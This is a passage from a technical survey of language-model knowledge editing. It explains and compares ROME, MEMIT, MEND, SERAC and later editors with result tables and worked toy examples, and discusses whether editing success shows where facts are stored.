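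To find the value, they kept all the weights fixed and treated the layer's output at that token as a vector they could adjust. Gradient descent changed this vector in up to 20 steps until the model gave the new answer a high probability. A second term in the objective penalised changes to the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still treat the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

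This protection was imperfect. After an edit attributing the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The key represents only the subject. The relation, such as "is located in", affects the edit only through the choice of value, so the layer adds much the same new vector whether a sentence is about the Space Needle's location or its height. This may partly explain why locate-then-edit methods often fail to respond to a change of relation, as *Precise Localization of Memories* found.

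One ROME edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on a single graphics processor.

### Results on CounterFact

Many existing tests used new statements to which a model already assigned a fairly high probability, which made editing look easier than it is. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also includes two rephrasings of the statement and ten prompts about neighbours, meaning other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent.

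An edit succeeds on the edited prompt and its rephrasings if the new answer is more probable than the old one. It succeeds on the neighbours if the old answer remains more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three success rates, which is low if any one of them is low.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning, which here means further training of one layer on the new statement. They also tested a version of fine-tuning that limits how much each weight can change, Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons, and MEND, which uses a separately trained network to compute the edit. The table gives the 2022 results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J. All figures except the overall score are percentages.

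| Model and method | Overall score | Edited prompt | Rephrasings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
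| Fine-tuning | 25.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Nearly every method could change the answer to the edited prompt, so the methods differ in the last two columns. With fine-tuning, the edit carried over to rephrasings but also changed the answers for many neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning protected the neighbours better but failed on about half of the rephrasings. ROME did well on both, and its score on neighbours in GPT-2 XL fell by less than three points. The knowledge neurons method barely improved on the unedited model.

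The version of MEND in the table had been trained on general text. When Meng and colleagues trained it on CounterFact, its success rate on rephrased prompts for GPT-2 XL rose to 97.0%, but the correct answer remained the more likely one on only 5.5% of the neighbour prompts.

These tests compare only two answers, so an edit can pass even if a third answer is the most probable. ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL did more than the test required, making the new answer on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.

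The edits also affected the text the model generated freely. After an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model continued "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with St Peter's Basilica. Fifteen volunteers compared text produced after editing with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

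Meng and colleagues acknowledged that the edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Niu, Liu, Zhu and Penn later found similar failures when they reversed edited facts.

### Editing at other layers and tokens

If causal tracing finds where facts are stored, edits should work best there. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where success on both rephrasings and neighbours peaked in the middle layers. Success on rephrasings was highest at layer 18, close to the causal tracing peaks at layers 15 and 17.

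Editing attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the late site, made the model repeat the inserted statement when given the original prompt, but the change did not carry over to other sentences. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model still described the tower as a symbol of France.

Meng and colleagues read these results as confirming that the middle feed-forward layers store factual associations. The agreement between the two experiments supports this reading, but the argument has a gap. Restoring a single feed-forward layer generally had almost no effect, yet rewriting a single layer was enough to install a new fact. The optimisation can make v\* as different from the layer's usual output as it needs to be, so one layer can produce an effect that the original model may have spread over many. The edit therefore shows that a middle layer can store a fact, but not that the original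 fact was stored there. Hase and others later directly challenged the link between tracing results and editing success.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts.

First, MEMIT no longer requires the layer to return each new value exactly. It minimises the squared errors on the old and new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of V₁ are the new values, the update is

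W′ = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number λ that sets how strongly the update protects old associations. For GPT-J, λ was 15,000.

In the invented example, with C₀ = [[1, 0], [0, 4]] and the same new pair, the change to W is about [[0.89, 0.22], [0, 0]], which is ROME's update scaled to 56%. The layer now returns (2.11, 1) for k\*, only part of the way to the target (3, 1). A smaller λ would bring the output closer to the target but disturb other keys more.

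Second, MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it finds a vector for the subject's last token after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply one-sixth of the required change, the edit to layer 4 one-fifth of what remains, and so on, with layer 8 supplying the rest. If every edit met its target, the layers would contribute equally. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each edit changes the input to the layers above it.

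On CounterFact, ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits but had begun to deteriorate by 32. The next table shows GPT-J after 10,000 edits. The last column measures the variety of the model's writing, and a low number means the text is repetitive.

| Method | Overall score | Edited prompt | Rephrasings | Neighbours | Variety of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
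| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

MEMIT was the only method that inserted most of the facts without badly damaging the model, although its success on neighbours fell by almost ten points. It reached an overall score of 82.0 in GPT-NeoX. Fine-tuning changed the answers but made the model's text very repetitive.

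ROME's three success rates of about 50% are what a model would score by choosing between the two answers at random. A different test suggests that the model had broken down. After ROME made 10,000 edits with true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With MEMIT, that accuracy was 26.6%, and the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly. Later researchers studied this kind of collapse and developed methods such as AlphaEdit to prevent it.

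Meng and colleagues also found that MEMIT worked better when it edited more of the layers that causal tracing had identified, and considerably worse when it edited late feed-forward layers or attention blocks instead. In a practical trial, they used MEMIT to edit the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for every edited prompt and for 94% of rephrasings.

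The choice of where to edit had to be adjusted for common-sense knowledge. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-2 Large and XL whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. The original models performed poorly and showed no causal pattern, as expected when the noise has little correct behaviour to disrupt. After fine-tuning on the task, clear patterns appeared at the subject, the verb and the object. Applying MEMIT only at the subject gave poor results. A version that could also edit at the verb or object, with a better choice of layers, beat further fine-tuning by almost 11 points of F1, a measure of accuracy, on each of two datasets.

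MEMIT took 7.44 hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, while ROME took 12.29 hours. Methods that skip the search for a location were faster, with fine-tuning taking about 29 minutes and MEND 98 seconds. MEMIT spent 6.54 hours finding the target vectors one at a time, which several processors could do in parallel. MEND's time excludes the hours or days needed to train its editing network, and at 10,000 edits it left the model almost unchanged.

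## How can a model be edited without first locating the fact?

ROME and MEMIT rewrite weights at a site that causal tracing has identified. Two other editing methods skip this search. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which trains small networks to turn an ordinary training gradient into a better weight change. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), by the same group, introduced SERAC, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate memory.

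### Reliability, generality and locality

A model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as the UK's prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken office. An editing method is given one question and the desired answer, and must change the model so that it gives that answer. Mitchell and colleagues judge the edit by three criteria. It is reliable if the model gives the new answer to the edited question, "Who is the prime minister of the UK?". It is general if the model also gives the new answer to rephrasings, such as "Who is the UK PM?". It is local if predictions for unrelated inputs, such as "What sports team does Messi play for?", barely change.

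They define locality with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original model's probabilities p with the edited model's probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), summed over the possible answers y

This measure is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the edited model gives a low probability to answers that had a high probability under the original model. In its results, the paper combines reliability and generality into edit success, the share of correct answers across the edited question and its rephrasings. For locality, it reports drawdown, the loss of accuracy (or rise in perplexity) on other inputs.

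According to Mitchell and colleagues, fine-tuning on the single corrected example tends to overfit, which harms both generality and locality.

### Splitting the gradient into two vectors

MEND starts from the same gradient as fine-tuning but transforms it before changing any weights. This is difficult because the gradient is large. For a weight matrix with d = 10,000 rows and columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, and even a linear function mapping it to a rank-one change would need 2d³ parameters, or two trillion.

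However, the gradient for one token contains far fewer independent numbers than that. Let u be the vector that enters the matrix W, z = Wu the vector that leaves it, and L the loss. The weight in row i and column j affects only the output zᵢ, in proportion to uⱼ. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · uⱼ = δᵢuⱼ

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The whole gradient is therefore the outer product δuᵀ. An editor can work on the two vectors δ and u, which together have 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

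The invented two-neuron model shows how changing these vectors can help an editor. Its value vectors are v₁ = (0.5, 2) and v₂ = (1, 0), and its activations on the prompt about Ireland are u = (3, 0). Suppose we want it to answer "London" instead of "Dublin". For the loss −log P(London), δ is the model's probabilities minus the desired ones, which is (0.03 − 1, 0.97 − 0) = (−0.97, 0.97). The table compares a fine-tuning step of size 0.3 with a step that replaces u with ũ = (3, −0.6).

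| | Fine-tuning, δuᵀ | Adjusted, δũᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| New v₁ | (1.37, 1.13) | (1.37, 1.13) |
| New v₂ | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.17) |
| Final vector, Ireland | (6.12, 4.38) | (6.12, 4.38) |
| Final vector, England (originally (7.5, 1)) | (8.37, 0.13) | (7.5, 1) |

Both steps raise the probability of "London" on the Irish prompt to about 85%. Fine-tuning also shifts the scores on the English prompt, whose activations are (1, 5). The adjusted step leaves those scores unchanged because ũ is at right angles to the English prompt's activations (3 × 1 − 0.6 × 5 = 0). ROME gets a similar benefit from the matrix C⁻¹, which it computes from ordinary text, whereas MEND has to learn the adjustment.

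The adjusted step also changes v₂, so, like the earlier edit to this neuron's key, it alters weights that contributed nothing to "Dublin".

### Training the editor

MEND joins u and δ into one vector c, after scaling each entry to a standard range, and passes it through a small network:

h = c + ReLU(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁c + b) + o₁)

(ũ, δ̃) = h + ReLU(s₂ ⊙ (U₂V₂h) + o₂)

The matrices U and V are narrow, which keeps the number of parameters low. Weight matrices of the same shape share one editor network, except for the scales s and offsets o, which are specific to each layer. At the start of training U₁ and U₂ are zero and the network returns its input unchanged, so MEND begins close to ordinary fine-tuning and learns to improve on it. The edit itself is a single step,

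W′ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size for each layer. When the question and answer contain several tokens, MEND transforms the two vectors for each token and adds up the products, so the total change can have a rank above one.

To train the editor, Mitchell and colleagues used tens of thousands of example edits. For each one, they applied the edit, then measured

loss = 0.1 × (−log P(new answer | rephrased question)) + KL(original‖edited) on an unrelated input

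The first term of the loss is small when the edit carries over to a rephrasing, and the second is small when the edit leaves unrelated predictions alone. Training adjusted only the editor's parameters to reduce this loss, not the model's own weights. It took less than a day on a single graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. After that, a new edit needs only one gradient and one pass through the editor.

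Before training the editor, the researchers had to decide which weights it could change. In GPT-style models and BERT, they chose the feed-forward matrices in the last three layers. In T5 and BART, which have an encoder to process the input and a decoder to generate the output, they chose those in the last two layers of each. They did not test where any of the facts were stored.

### Results on large models

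The main rival was KnowledgeEditor, which De Cao, Aziz and Titov introduced in 2021. It also trains a network to compute edits, but that network receives the question, the old answer and the new answer as text. It outputs a mask m, which rescales each entry of the gradient, an offset b and a step size α:

θ′ = θ − α(m ⊙ gradient) + b

Mitchell and colleagues argue that because the network does not take the gradient as an input, it lacks information about which parameters most affect the answer.

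The task for two T5 models was question answering. For GPT-Neo and GPT-J, it was to continue a Wikipedia passage with a particular ten-token text. The table gives edit success in per cent. "With penalty" means fine-tuning with the KL term added.

| Method | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | GPT-J (6 billion) | T5-XL (2.8 billion) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55 | 80 | 58 | 87 |
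| Fine-tuning with penalty | 40 | 36 | 55 | 85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| MEND | 81 | 88 | 88 | 89 |

MEND scored highest on all four models, but these results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it is the only approach that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion parameters. On T5-XXL, the only model that large in the table, fine-tuning scored within two points of MEND, and every method reduced accuracy on other questions by less than 0.1 points. MEND's advantage is clearer on GPT-J, where it raised perplexity on other text by 0.031, compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning.

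The passage task is also a lenient test of generality, because its "rephrasings" are the same passage with part of the beginning removed.

KnowledgeEditor had worked well on small models, with 95% success on BERT-base and 98% on BART-base. On the passage task it had only 25% success, even with an 82-million-parameter model. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that its mask and offset can't carry enough information for a ten-token answer, because each has rank one regardless of the text's length.

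MEND's success rate fell when it made many edits at once. It uses the unedited weights to compute each change separately, then adds the changes together, so nothing prevents them from interfering with one another. On BART-base, success was 98% for one edit, 89% for 25, 78% for 75 and 67% for 125. (The 89% is from the paper's table; its text gives 96%.) The success rate of Editable Neural Networks, an older method that retrains the whole model in advance to make it easier to edit, fell much faster, from 99% to 11%.

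A single edit could also change answers that should have stayed the same. After an edit made a T5 model name Opel as the maker of the Astra, the model still attributed the Mustang to Ford and the Wrangler to Jeep, but it also attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. The training loss used random unrelated inputs, so few were similar enough to the edited question to train the editor to avoid such mistakes.

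### Do the best layers for editing contain the fact?

MEND was more successful when it edited feed-forward matrices than when it edited attention matrices in the same layers, with success rates of 88% versus 54% on GPT-J and 89% versus 78% on T5-XXL. Mitchell and colleagues note that this fits the view of feed-forward layers as memories, but they also offer the simpler explanation that feed-forward layers contain most of the weights, so an editor has more of them to change.

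The best layers can also depend on what the edit should achieve. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the rephrased questions in MEND's training loss with questions that follow from the new fact. After learning that Keir Starmer is prime minister, for example, a model should be able to say when the prime minister was born. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, they separated questions whose answer appears word for word in the edit from those whose answer does not:

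| Method | Answer in the edit | Answer not in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

After a MEND edit, the model could repeat the new answer but not use it. PropMEND did as well on the harder questions as placing the fact in the prompt, but this ability was mostly limited to the kinds of facts it had trained on. In a second test, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, PropMEND's accuracy was 64.0% when the relations and the real-world entities were familiar from training and 17.7% when neither was. Placing the fact in the prompt gave 63.1% and 51.9%, respectively.

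Liu and colleagues found that the top layers, MEND's default, were a poor choice for this purpose. In the 28-layer Qwen model, accuracy on familiar relations and entities was 41.2% when PropMEND edited the top five layers and 56.7% when it edited the five below them. Editing near the top may work less well because it leaves few layers in which the model can combine the new fact with what it already knows. If so, the better result from editing lower layers does not show that the old fact was stored there.

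### Choosing layers for each edit

Later learned editors are mainly designed to keep working over long sequences of edits. MALMEN replaces MEND's simple addition with a least-squares calculation that accounts for conflicts between simultaneous edits. DAFNet's editor combines information across a sequence of edits. RLEdit trains the editor with reinforcement learning over whole sequences, so the editor also has to work on a model that earlier edits have changed.

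Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, added a second network that chooses which layers to change. It receives the vectors u and δ for each candidate layer, gives each layer a score and selects the top half. A MEND-style or MALMEN-style editor then changes only those layers. To train the chooser, Wang and colleagues rewarded it for doing better than an edit of all the candidates:

reward = loss when editing every candidate layer − loss when editing the chosen layers

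They made 8,000 edits to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), one after another, using questions from zsRE. The last column shows accuracy on the earliest edits after all 8,000 had been made.

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.6% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MALMEN | 5.1% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
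| DAFNet | 21.2% | 20.4% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| RLEdit | 81.4% | 79.5% | 42.7% | 70.7% |
| HiEdit | 82.1% | 80.0% | 48.4% | 75.2% |

MEND's collapse is not very surprising, because its editor trains only on the original model and was not designed for thousands of successive edits. HiEdit and RLEdit both improved the model's answers to unrelated questions, perhaps because the edits also taught it how to answer questions in this format.

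Wang and colleagues suggest that different pieces of knowledge are stored in different layers and that HiEdit finds the relevant ones. In a small sample, HiEdit tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for questions about music, and layers 14 and 15 for questions about disease. Their tests of other ways to choose layers can help check this explanation. All rows below use a MEND-style editor with 12 candidate matrices.

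| Matrices changed | Edited questions | Unrelated questions | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chosen by HiEdit | 83.6% | 41.8% | 73.7% |
| Six chosen at random | 80.1% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| All 12 | 80.1% | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| Six with the largest gradients | 74.6% | 23.3% | 58.9% |

Choosing layers at random worked almost as well on the edited questions. HiEdit mainly reduced side effects, so it may select layers where a change does little harm rather than layers that contain the fact. The paper's own comparison with random choices shows a larger difference, but its figures for HiEdit match those of the MALMEN-style version. Choosing layers by the size of the gradient worked worse than choosing at random, even though the gradient measures how strongly each weight affects the loss. HiEdit also starts from the gradient, but it learns how to use it from the results of earlier edits.

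The set of candidate matrices is another reason not to read the choices as showing where facts are stored. In Llama 3, the researchers allowed changes to matrices in layers 11–15 and 18–24 for zsRE, but in layers 22–30 for CounterFact. They took both sets of layers from settings that had worked well for RLEdit. The candidates are also matrices of incoming weights, whereas ROME rewrites outgoing weights.

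Editing at a fixed site is still common. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, adapts MEND's network to models that process both images and text, and applies it at a layer chosen in advance.

### Leaving the weights alone

An appendix to the MEND paper describes a much simpler editor. It stores the edited question's average final-layer vector together with the new answer. When a later question produces a vector close enough to the stored one, the system returns the stored answer. On zsRE, this lookup table reached more than 99% edit success, compared with 98% for MEND, with the same drawdown. An editor can therefore do well on all three criteria without changing any weights.

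The lookup table failed almost completely on the long Wikipedia passages. It was also sensitive to the distance threshold for a match, and doubling that threshold lowered accuracy on other questions by 22 points.

SERAC replaces the fixed threshold and the stored answer with two trained networks. It has three parts besides the original (base) model:

- an edit memory, which stores each edit as text
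- a scope classifier, which estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit
- a counterfactual model, a separate language model that answers questions as though an edit were true

Suppose the memory contains the edit "What is the capital of Ireland? Cork", along with an edit about the UK's prime minister, and a user asks "Which country has Cork as its capital?". The classifier compares the question with each edit and might return 0.81 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The highest score meets the 0.5 threshold, so SERAC passes the text of the Irish edit and the question to the counterfactual model, which should answer "Ireland". If the user instead asks for the capital of Iceland, the highest score might be 0.2, in which case SERAC sends the question to the base model, which answers exactly as it did before the edit.

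ROME's edits usually failed on this kind of reversed question. SERAC can handle it because the counterfactual model receives the edit as text, and its training includes questions that follow from an edit as well as simple rephrasings.

In its cheaper form, the classifier converts the edit and the question into vectors separately and computes

score = exp(−|e − q|²)

where e and q are the two vectors. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.69. A slower version processes the two texts together, which helps when small differences matter, such as the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. The researchers trained the classifier on pairs of edits and questions labelled as related or unrelated, and trained the counterfactual model separately to give the right answer to related questions. Neither step needs access to the base model's weights.

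### SERAC against MEND

Mitchell and colleagues applied ten edits at once and compared SERAC with MEND, fine-tuning and a lookup table. The hard questions include true-or-false questions and questions whose answers follow from the edit. They also include questions that closely resemble the edited one, which are used to test locality. "Changed" is the share of answers that changed on questions outside the scope of the edits.

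| Test | Fine-tuning | Lookup | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, success | 57.2% | 94.4% | 82.3% | 98.6% |
| Standard questions, changed | 5.4% | 5.1% | 18.7% | 0.9% |
| Hard questions, success | 32.1% | 51.5% | 47.8% | 91.3% |
| Hard questions, changed | 10.9% | 13.2% | 25.5% | 2.8% |
| Fact-checking, success | 60.1% | 56.5% | 59.8% | 87.7% |
| Fact-checking, changed | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

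SERAC had the highest success rate on every test, although in fact-checking it changed more unrelated answers than the other methods. With 75 edits, its performance on the standard questions barely declined, while the share of unrelated answers that MEND changed was larger than the share of edited answers it got right. SERAC only adds each edit to a list, so making edits one by one gives the same result as making them together.

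These results depend on the counterfactual model. When the researchers kept the classifier but had the base model answer with the relevant edit added to its input, success on the standard questions was only 48.7%. Most of SERAC's errors on the hard questions came from the classifier, which decides which questions an edit affects. It recognised 85.5% of the hard questions that were in scope, while the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of them correctly.

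SERAC also accepts instructions that have no single right answer. The edit "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative" changed a chatbot's replies from calling bananas one of its favourite foods to expressing dislike of them. MEND scored about 49% on such edits and SERAC 99%.

SERAC gives no information about where the base model stores a fact. It treats the base model as a black box, so the same trained editor worked almost equally well with T5 models of several sizes. The old answer is still in the base model's weights, and deleting the edit from SERAC's memory would bring it back. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to remove private information from a model, since a person with access to the weights could run the base model without SERAC.

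SERAC also has practical drawbacks. It needs a set of example edits for training, and its memory grows with every edit, though only by about three kilobytes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the memory. That would put the edits into the weights, but ordinary training would determine where.

### Other memory-based editors

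Like SERAC, many later editing methods keep new knowledge separate from old, but they differ in what they store and where they intervene. As *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes, IKE puts worked examples in the prompt to teach the model to prefer a new fact to its own answer. GRACE keeps a table that maps certain internal states to replacements, so it intervenes inside the network instead of choosing between two models as SERAC does. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) introduces LightEdit, which selects relevant facts and lowers the probability of the model's old answer.

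Other systems store edits as extra weights. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes WISE, which has a main memory for knowledge from pretraining and a side memory for edits. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) puts edits into small add-on matrices and freezes the original weights. The designers of these systems know where a new fact is stored because they chose the location, but the old fact could be anywhere in the original weights.

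## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

ROME's results left open whether the edited layer had stored the original fact, because an edit can succeed at one site when others matter just as much. A model with two weights is enough to show the problem:

y = w₂w₁x

Suppose a model computes y = w₁w₂x, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so that an input of x = 1 gives 6. Raising either w₁ to 4 or w₂ to 6 doubles the output. Further testing cannot distinguish the two edits, because both edited models compute y = 12x and would get the same scores for generality and locality. Ablation cannot distinguish the weights either, since setting either one to zero makes the output zero.

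As the two-neuron example in the first section showed, an edit can even succeed at a site that contributed nothing to the original answer.

### Comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. Researchers had often checked a localisation result by editing the site it identified. Hase and colleagues objected that this check doesn't establish whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edit has to be at that site, or whether another site would be better.

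They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers:

tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

rewrite score = (Q(after) − Q(before)) / (1 − Q(before))

P is the probability of the true answer in the three tracing runs, and Q is the probability of the new, false answer before and after a ROME edit. A value of 1 means, for tracing, that restoration recovered everything the noise removed and, for editing, that the edit made the new answer certain. The researchers restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and applied ROME separately at nine layers.

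For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing GPT-J. Some peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, although their exact positions depend partly on how many layers the experimenter restores together. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers, whereas it should be positive if edits work best where tracing finds the fact.

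Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

The 94.7% of variation explained mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the other eight layers tested. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at each of those eight, but the published error figures imply a score near zero at the last. An edit to the last layer changes the output at the subject's final token, but no attention block remains to carry that change to the end of the prompt. The other eight scores are all so high that little variation is left for tracing to predict.

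Scores on rephrased prompts are a better test because they varied more within each layer. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in these scores, so tracing could have explained much of the rest, but adding it raised the total only to 30.3%.

### How the averages can agree

Meng and colleagues had taken the match between their layer-by-layer editing results and causal tracing as confirmation of where the model stores facts, but they compared averages over many facts. An invented example with two facts and three layers shows how averages can agree when the individual facts do not:

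| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Edit success, either fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Averaged over facts A and B, the tracing effect and editing success both peak at layer 2, but neither fact's own tracing effect peaks there. At layer 1, the tracing effect is six times as large for fact A as for fact B, yet editing works equally well for both. For a given layer, then, the tracing result doesn't help predict whether an edit will succeed.

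The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit should preserve. Hase and colleagues measured how well the edited model still predicted descriptions of the subject that it had generated before the edit. On this measure, editing later layers generally worked better than editing earlier ones, roughly the opposite of the pattern for the other measures.

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because most facts may be spread across many layers, in which case every edit would touch part of the original. For ROME, tracing raised the explained variation only from 92.7% to 92.9%. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with questions from zsRE, and with a method that replaces causal tracing by setting the feed-forward outputs at the subject to zero. This method does not add noise to the input, a step Zhang and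 Nanda had questioned. The experiments cover only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Making editing more like tracing

Tracing and ROME ask for different things. Tracing restores a true answer after damage to the input, whereas ROME installs a false answer on an intact input. Hase and colleagues wondered whether this difference explained the poor match, so they compared the usual task, which they call Error Injection, with four variants. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

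- Error Injection: make "Sweden" more probable.
- Tracing Reversal: make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- Fact Erasure: make "Spain" less probable.
- Fact Amplification: make "Spain" more probable.
- Fact Forcing: add noise to the subject, then make "Spain" more probable despite the noise.

They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The five-layer edits could cover exactly the layers that tracing had restored. For each task, the table shows a method for which tracing helped most. The last two columns give the share of variation in rewrite scores that the regression explained.

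| Task | Method | Layer only | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Tracing Reversal | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact Erasure | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact Amplification | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Across all 20 combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from Fact Forcing, which, like tracing, uses a noisy input and aims to recover the true answer. The noise seems to be responsible, because Fact Amplification has the same goal without the noise and showed a weaker relationship. Fact Forcing has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer correctly about a subject hidden by noise.

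For Fact Erasure, tracing added no more than 0.3 points with any method. This result is more surprising, because knowing where the model keeps a fact would seem useful for deleting it.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, and that where to intervene to change the fact is a separate question. They accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average at that token than elsewhere.

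### The best possible edit at a random site

An edit can fail because the site is wrong or because the edit is poorly designed. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) separated these explanations by searching for the best edit at each site. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, using questions from TruthfulQA and Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

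The experiment began with an existing method, inference-time intervention. This method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It edits each selected head by adding a fixed vector to the head's output. The vector points from the average output for untruthful answers towards the average for truthful ones. A separate language model judged whether the edited model's answers were truthful and informative.

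With this method, the selected heads clearly outperformed 16 random sets of 16 heads. But the same activations determined both which heads were selected and how they were edited. A head with an inaccurate probe might also have received a poor edit, even if a better edit would have worked there.

To find better edits, Wang and Veitch used IPO, a method for training a model to prefer some answers to others. For a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful answer y⁻ to the same question, the quantity to minimise is

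[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]²

where π₀ and π are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. The two logarithms measure how far the edit has shifted the model towards the truthful answer. The constant τ sets a target for that shift, so that training does not push it up without limit.

They then restricted the change to chosen heads. Let o be the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and W the matrix that converts it into an addition to the residual stream. They replaced W with W + Wbaᵀ, which adds

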